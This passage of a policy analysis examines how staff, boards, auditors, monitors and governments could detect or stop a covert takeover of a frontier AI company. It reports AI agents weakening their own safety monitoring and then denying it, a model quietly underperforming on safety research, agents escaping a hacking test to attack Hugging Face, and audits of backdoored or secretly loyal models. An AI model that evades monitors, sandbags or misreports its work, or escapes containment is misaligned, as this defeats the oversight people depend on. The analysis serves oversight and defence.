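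As a compromise, companies could give several independent bodies full access to any model their staff use. These might be testing institutes in two or three countries and a non-profit laboratory. UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a model the public cannot use.

Relying on a single body would be risky because it might fear losing its access, and a government institute might answer to a politician who was part of the plot. If three bodies each had an even chance of noticing and reporting a danger, and their chances were independent, at least one would raise the alarm seven times in eight. In practice, they would probably use similar tests and miss similar things, and each additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. The bodies would also need a lot of computing power to find out what the company could do with its own. Anthropic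 has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. That would move the power to choose who gets access from the company to the new body.

### Waiting before use

Selling or sharing a model gives other people access that staff already have. A company can also slow down its own use of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in AI development but argued that companies had to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He announced two measures that go beyond delaying releases.

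Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, would like a law that makes all frontier developers wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the parameters better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

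AI Futures Project used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the calculation, only the training run is delayed. Researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than one that started in November.

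Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Releasing its next product six weeks late may well be costly for Anthropic. But if Lifland is right, the delay barely slows progress towards dangerous AI, and its value depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time. If the parameters are much harder to steal by January, Anthropic will have done roughly what METR recommended, which was to improve security before building a more powerful model.

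Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay is real. In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, thought an employee would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic repeats it for each new model, because the researchers must use a slightly older model during each wait. At today's pace, two weeks make little difference. If progress were ten times as fast, the older model would be behind by the equivalent of 140 days of progress at today's pace, and the wait would slow research much more. Amodei therefore compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

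The estimates below come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Both sets of estimates use the same AI Futures Project model.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
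| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. His estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The figures are much more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. By these estimates, a permanent 14-day wait gains far more time than a single six-week delay in training, but neither comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

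In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, humanity would gain only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that because research continues with the previous model.

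Slowing the feedback loop would give rivals and governments more time to react to a takeover led by an AI or a person. But Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only capabilities research. By itself, it would not stop a chief executive from asking a new model, on its first day, to plan a political campaign or look for flaws in military software.

A broader rule could cover those uses as well. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact parameters, for each new version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if the company needed a corrected model to stop one that was already doing damage.

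The auditor could later use the hash to check that staff were using the version that had completed its wait. But the auditor would not learn of a version the company had never registered unless someone inside reported it or the auditor could see what was running on the company's computers.

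## What can staff, boards, auditors and monitoring inside a company catch?

Training a model currently takes several people, even if the company never registers it with an auditor. Engineers prepare the data, reserve the chips and watch the run for faults, and their colleagues can see the code changes, compute use and test results. A chief executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would need some of these people to help and the rest to accept an innocent explanation, like the OpenBrain chief executive's story about insider threats.

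### How many people would have to stay quiet?

A takeover plan is much less likely to stay secret if many people know about it. If n people know, and each independently has a chance p of exposing it before the takeover is complete, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | Secret survives if p is 1% | Secret survives if p is 5% | Secret survives if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
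| 200 | 13% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |

A careful plotter would choose people who were loyal to him or afraid of him, so he would be less likely to be exposed than if he picked staff at random. But people don't decide independently whether to speak up, and one colleague's doubts might give others courage. Staff who know nothing of the plot can also expose it by accident, for example by asking why somebody wanted a training run with no logs.

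Automation reduces the number of people who would have to stay quiet about a covert takeover. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Engineers still direct and review the work, but someone who approves a hundred changes a day understands each one less well than the person who would once have written it.

Forethought describes how a company could lose the check its human staff provide without anyone intending it. In its scenario, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. Later, someone tells the AI to put a secret loyalty into the next model. Some of the engineers it replaced might have refused, but the AI complies because the instruction is unethical but not illegal.

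Forethought wants companies to train their research AI to refuse to insert secret loyalties into AI systems or help anyone bypass security. If every copy refused, this could be a stronger obstacle than a few engineers brave enough to refuse. But it would work only if nobody could swap in a "helpful-only" version, one trained without such refusals, so a company would have to guard those versions closely, even from its own leaders.

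### What staff have done with their leverage

AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because so few people can do their jobs. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but standout researchers have received $5 million or more a year. The essay acknowledges that company leaders still control the budgets, that probably no single employee can stop a release, and that others will replace those who resign. If AI did most of the research, staff would have much less power to influence the company by threatening to leave.

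In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and later had 1,324 (Willison 2026).

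The letter shows that many insiders are worried and willing to say so under their own names, but they were not defying their employers. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki both signed it, and OpenAI issued a statement of support (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

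An earlier letter is a better test of what staff can do when their employers disagree with them. During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI agreed to supply the department anyway. But the signatories were objecting to a contract their managers could defend in public, and employees might do much more to stop a coup.

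Individual employees can attract far more attention by resigning. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the first of the equity was still two months from vesting, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as a way to raise Anthropic's valuation. By the time of the Axios report, the announcement had been viewed more than 115 million times. According to a 10 September report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, three senators were working on an AI safety bill largely because of Coxon's resignation.

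David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the models improve. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures.

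Both were warning about recklessness, which is visible to far more people inside a company than a secret plot would be. But an engineer who found evidence of a plot would have something much more specific to report, and Coxon's experience suggests that the public and Congress could hear it within days. Robinson also said that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. When most of the staff are new, fewer of them know what normal practice looks like, and they may not recognize an unusual order.

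Employees who speak up can risk losing money or their jobs. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, and those colleagues may decide it is safer to say nothing.

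### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, protects any employee who tells the authorities that a company has broken the law's rules, such as by lying about catastrophic risks or failing to report a serious incident. Companies must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The public never sees these summaries, so staff may be the only people who can tell that one is false.

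The law also protects some employees, called "covered employees", who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. They are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover a large share of the staff, including everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. Contractors are not covered, although companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

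The definition of catastrophic risk fits an AI-led takeover much better than a leader-led one. Under *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law), a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A rogue AI that took over its company's computers could easily qualify. But LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person does not qualify, however large it is. A lawyer might argue that a secretly loyal model evades its users' control, but a quiet takeover might not involve any single incident that meets either threshold.

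An engineer who found a plan to overthrow the government would have stronger protection, because such a plan is a crime and California's general whistleblower law covers reports of crimes to the authorities. The gap in protection comes earlier, when the engineer has seen only a strange training run or an order to switch off some logs. A report would be most useful at that stage, but neither of these is clearly illegal or clearly catastrophic.

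SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel, give whoever uses it monthly updates, and show the reports to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. Under the text published by FindLaw, they need not show a report to an officer or director it accuses. If an engineer reported a suspicious training run without knowing that the chief executive had ordered it, this exception would not apply, and the chief executive could read the report. Directors who waited for the quarterly summary might read it too late.

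A company that punishes a whistleblower faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent. If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could help someone who lost a job, but a court case would probably take longer than a rapid takeover.

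Federal law had no whistleblower protection specifically for employees of AI companies in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the proposals. The strongest was Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. According to Capitol Releases, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with lost pay and damages. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly the same protections and extended them to contractors. Under this standard, an engineer worried about a secret loyalty would have to explain why it was a danger to national security, but would not have to predict a disaster of a particular size.

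### Can the board remove a chief executive?

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no whistleblower can do. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reversed its decision. Altman returned after five days of pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025), and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

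The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Brookings treats the episode as proof of how much power employees have. The episode also shows that employees may use that power to protect a chief executive from the people supposed to oversee him. OpenAI's staff might have sided with the board if it had published evidence of a serious crime, but directors facing a covert takeover might have only suspicions.

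The result could be quite different at a company where AI did most of the work. If the AI obeyed whoever legally held the office of chief executive, the board could replace him quickly without fearing a mass resignation. But if it obeyed him personally, he could still control the workforce after being dismissed. To keep its power to remove him as the company automated, the board would need to know whom the AI would obey, and have someone test this before a crisis.

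Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce risks, up to stopping the release of a model. That power would be more useful against a takeover if the committee also had a clear right to stop the company from using a model internally. When the structure took effect, the Foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members, including Altman. Directors who sit on both boards and hear about the company mainly from its managers will not learn much more from the second seat.

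Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally chooses most of its board. Because the trustees have no financial stake, staff and investors would have less reason to suspect them of acting for their own profit. But the trustees do not run the company, so they would have to learn of a plot from someone who does, then persuade or replace enough directors to act. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule survives the public share sale, the founders, with just over half of the votes, could block such a change but could not make it alone.

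Under either structure, directors have little chance of noticing a secret loyalty on their own. They could improve their chances by hiring technical staff who report only to them and can inspect models and logs without asking management. The *Researchers United?* essay also suggests letting employees elect a representative to the board. An engineer who suspected something could then talk to a director the chief executive had not chosen.

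### Who watches the logs?

A company can record every request to its models and every change to its training code, but the records are useful only if somebody reads them. If nobody could switch the recording off, a chief executive could not plot with an unlogged model the way OpenBrain's chief executive does.

People could read only a tiny fraction of what a large AI company's models write. If OpenAI's chips generated the 10 trillion tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate, more than 60 million people would have to read full-time to keep up. Companies therefore use AI to do most of the monitoring and pass suspicious cases to staff. If AI agents carried out 20 million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand, staff would get about 20,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would occupy more than 400 people. A less sensitive monitor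 would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

The agents can also interfere with the monitoring. According to ABC News, OpenAI said on 20 October 2026 that in two recent cases, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI discovered both cases, so the agents had not defeated all its checks. But they evidently had enough access to change the system meant to monitor them, and a chief executive will usually have more access than an agent.

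Two weeks later, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect this, although staff had noticed odd behaviour in the model's work. As companies automate more research, fewer people will work closely enough with the models to notice such behaviour.

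OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The difference between refusing openly and quietly doing poor work matters for Forethought's proposal that research AI should refuse to help a plotter, because an open refusal leaves a record that a reviewer can follow up. Quietly doing poor work might hinder a plotter for a while, but the company could not tell it from sabotage by an AI with its own goals.

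METR's 2026 study of four AI developers is an early example of an outside organisation examining internal risks at several companies at once.

Monitoring an executive is technically no harder than monitoring an engineer. The company could require two people from different departments to approve any use of a helpful-only model, any training run above a certain size and any change to the logging. It could also send a copy of the logs somewhere management does not control. Forethought says that a company's security should hold even against its senior executives. This is difficult because the people who approve the requests and read the logs usually owe their jobs to those executives.

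Managers can easily close an internal safety team, as OpenAI has shown. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which was working on how to safely build AI smarter than people, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nothing suggests that anyone closed the team to hide something, but someone plotting a takeover could use the same power and give an equally ordinary reason.

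Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to a takeover. It thinks the safeguards would still help, partly because leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. Removing a safeguard also takes time, and staff could notice. A chief executive who wanted to act in secret would first have to cancel the two-person rule and explain why.

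### Can an audit find a secret loyalty?

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first realistic tests of whether auditors could find a goal that a developer had hidden. They trained a model at Anthropic to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, even when this made its answers worse for users, and not to reveal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what.

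Three teams found the hidden goal. They had the model's parameters and training data, so they could search the data for clues or look for suspicious concepts inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer does, and it failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result is strong evidence that access to the parameters and training data matters. The teams also had two advantages that a real auditor might lack, since they knew there was something to find and nobody had removed the incriminating training data.

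*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models that had hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and would not admit to them when asked. AI agents did the auditing. Their success depended heavily on how the test's developers had trained the models, and extra training against confessing made the behaviours harder to find. Tools that gave useful evidence in separate tests did not always help the agents identify the hidden behaviour. The benchmark lets researchers compare auditing methods, but it can't show how well any of them would work against a company that had spent months hiding one loyalty in its best model.

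An auditor who relies on ordinary conversations can miss loyalties that rarely show. If a million test conversations contain no disloyal act, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in a million. At 20 million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 60 disloyal acts. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that would act only during a constitutional crisis, or only on the chief executive's order, might behave well in any number of ordinary conversations. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that standard safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour from models deliberately trained to behave well until a particular signal appeared.

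Auditors therefore need to look at how a company made its model as well as how the model behaves. Forethought recommends that they examine the model itself, its training data and the code used to train it. They would also need records of which earlier models had helped with the training, since each generation of AI could pass a loyalty on to the next. And they would need some way to confirm that the model they inspected was the one in use. A company has good reason to refuse this much access, because a competitor could learn from the same material how to build the model. The company could let auditors work on its own premises and computers, but then it would control the equipment they relied on.

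The auditors would probably need AI to search so much material. A rival's model, if capable enough, would be safer to use than the company's own, which might have to investigate its own actions.

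## What can governments see, require and stop?

A company can refuse an auditor, but it has to answer a government with the legal authority to question it. Until recently, governments hardly used this power on models that companies kept for internal use. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues) said that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced AI "appears absent". The paper was written mostly by staff at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It argued that policymakers were concentrating on releases, while the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies and might never be released.

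### Rules that begin at release

METR had already warned that a model can do great harm before its release. Apollo Research adds that a model may have wider permissions inside a company than outside it, such as the right to change the company's code, and that its users may include other AI systems. Apollo's report focuses on two dangers: a scheming AI that gradually takes over the company's systems, and a small group that uses the company's AI to stage a coup.

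In other dangerous industries, safety rules apply before a product goes on sale. Companies that develop new pesticides, for example, have to meet them during research, even if they never sell anything. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed American and European legal texts on AI. In most of them, the word "deploy" could arguably cover a company's use of its own model, and a few covered such use explicitly. But a regulator who relied on the arguable reading would probably have to defend it in court first, which could take longer than the takeover.

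Stix and colleagues made five recommendations:

1. Companies should test a model for scheming before their staff use it, and have controls ready in case it schemes.
2. Written rules should determine who may use the most advanced internal models and for what, possibly with security clearances.
3. A technical team should monitor internal use, and a separate board should decide whether to allow it.
4. Companies should give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins.
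5. Companies and governments should agree on emergency plans in advance.

The first three would help most against an AI with its own goals. They would help less against a chief executive, who could probably choose the members of both the team and the board. The fourth is harder for him to get around, because once an agency has a system card, he can no longer hide the model's existence from it. Stix and colleagues suggest that a government could offer energy and better security in exchange for this information.

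Some of this has happened voluntarily. OpenAI says it introduced a mandatory check of GPT-6 Astra's alignment before wider internal use, along with monitoring of everything the model did, including its chain of thought. OpenAI can drop this rule because it set the rule itself.

### What the law now requires

Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, the first of them, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

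The text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA still follows the pattern that Apollo Research criticised. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company must publish a report on a new model only when it releases it. But the law also has separate duties for internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review those risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing, it must send the office a summary of any assessment of these risks.

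The bill was originally tougher. Amendments removed the internal assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies many of California's definitions but is stricter in a few places. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they need the regulator's agreement to change the quarterly schedule. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its main owners. This registration does not require the company to show that its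 model is safe.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission could hear about a model before training ends. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary Code of Practice (2025) that adds the details, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on them by the time they put the model on the market.

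But these duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. The Act's introductory text excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company and a regulator could disagree for a long time about whether an AI that designs the next commercial model is "essential" to a product.

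| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Over 10^25 operations, if on the EU market |
| Reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the regulator accepts | No regular report on internal use alone |
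| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, for models on the market |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", which the Code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

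The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum is larger and would be about $390 million for OpenAI, based on its 2025 revenue of $13 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Neither state law explicitly lets officials halt a model because it is dangerous.

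Suppose these laws applied to OpenBrain, whose chief executive secretly retrains the company's AI in August. The next quarterly summary might not be due until October, when his position is nearly impossible to challenge. The summary would cover only risks the company had assessed, and he would be very unlikely to order an assessment of his own plot.

The retraining might not count as a critical safety incident either. The definition of that term, like the definition of catastrophic risk, fits a takeover led by an AI better than one led by the head of the company. It includes a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but here the head of the company has ordered the deception.

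SB 53 was mainly meant to give policymakers better evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies tell them. They call the law a critical first step, but they also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Without the capacity to evaluate models, officials have little to compare a company's summary with.

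### The first test

An attack in July 2026 showed how little California's reporting rules covered. According to the state's later lawsuit, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold.

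The definitions make that conclusion understandable. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The remaining kind, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it.

Even a broader definition would not have produced an early warning. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor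 monitoring during tests months before the incident, and that the managers replied that testing had to keep up with the release schedule.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One proposal would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would extend the law to the period before release and force OpenAI's competitors to pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already promised to do.

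The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made more progress using laws that are not specific to AI. He opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. OpenAI told the state's investigators that agents had escaped its control during tests more than 80 times, the complaint says, but it had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

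California's complaint against OpenAI is good evidence that compulsory powers reveal things that voluntary disclosure does not. The state learned of about three times as many incidents as the public knew about, though the complaint is one side's account and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had been open about its response (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

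A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It is harder for a company to mislead several investigators than one, because it has to give them all the same story.

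Lawsuits are also slow. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of the attack and California's lawsuit, and a trial would take much longer. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The orders he wants would matter more than the money, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

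### How fast can Washington act?

The federal government moved much faster in 2026 and used powers Congress had not designed for AI. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order setting up early government access to new models, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

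A May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order also bars its use to create a mandatory licence (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Officials had until 1 August to design the details, including protections for companies' secrets (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

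Such a system could warn the government about a dangerous product and give it time to repair its own networks, but it would be much less useful against a takeover. A model that a company plans to keep for itself has no release date from which to count back 30 days, and a company with something to hide could decline to take part. A test of hacking ability would also miss a model whose main strength was political strategy.

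On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government showed that it did not need the companies' consent. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the June order says about licences.

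These actions are strong evidence that a state can sometimes move fast enough to keep up with an AI company. The Commerce Department took a leading company's best products off the market within days, without a new law, and kept them off for 19 days. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 suggests that a request can be enough once companies have seen what may follow if they refuse.

But the government was responding to models that Anthropic had just announced publicly. OpenBrain's chief executive announces nothing, so the government would first have to find out that there was something to stop. Export controls are also awkward for controlling what a company does internally, because they govern who may receive a technology. American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, which might let officials restrict some internal use, but a chief executive who needed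 only a handful of American colleagues could work around that.

Anthropic also complied. A company in the middle of a takeover might only pretend to comply. Customers can see when a company has withdrawn a product, but officials can't tell whether it has obeyed an order to stop using a model internally unless they have access to its computers or to someone who works there.

On 29 September, the White House tried a voluntary approach to what happens inside AI companies. The heads of the largest ones signed a "morally binding" commitment, which Trump also signed. According to Görgen, it encourages companies to put controls in place during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said is each company's own board.

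The commitment covers an earlier stage than the June order because it applies during training. An honest board would also learn more from an outside auditor than from its own managers. But no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the commitment. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" without specifying them. If a chief executive had already won over his board, the auditor's warning would go to the people least likely to act on it.

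Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but gave it no members, timetable or powers. In early November, the administration was refusing to release details of the June framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The American government has shown that it can stop a product quickly, but not that it can detect a secret project quickly. Responding faster to known dangers would not solve this, because officials also need to learn about a danger while it is still inside the company.

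### The fight over new federal powers

Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would give officials much more access at that stage. It proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training.

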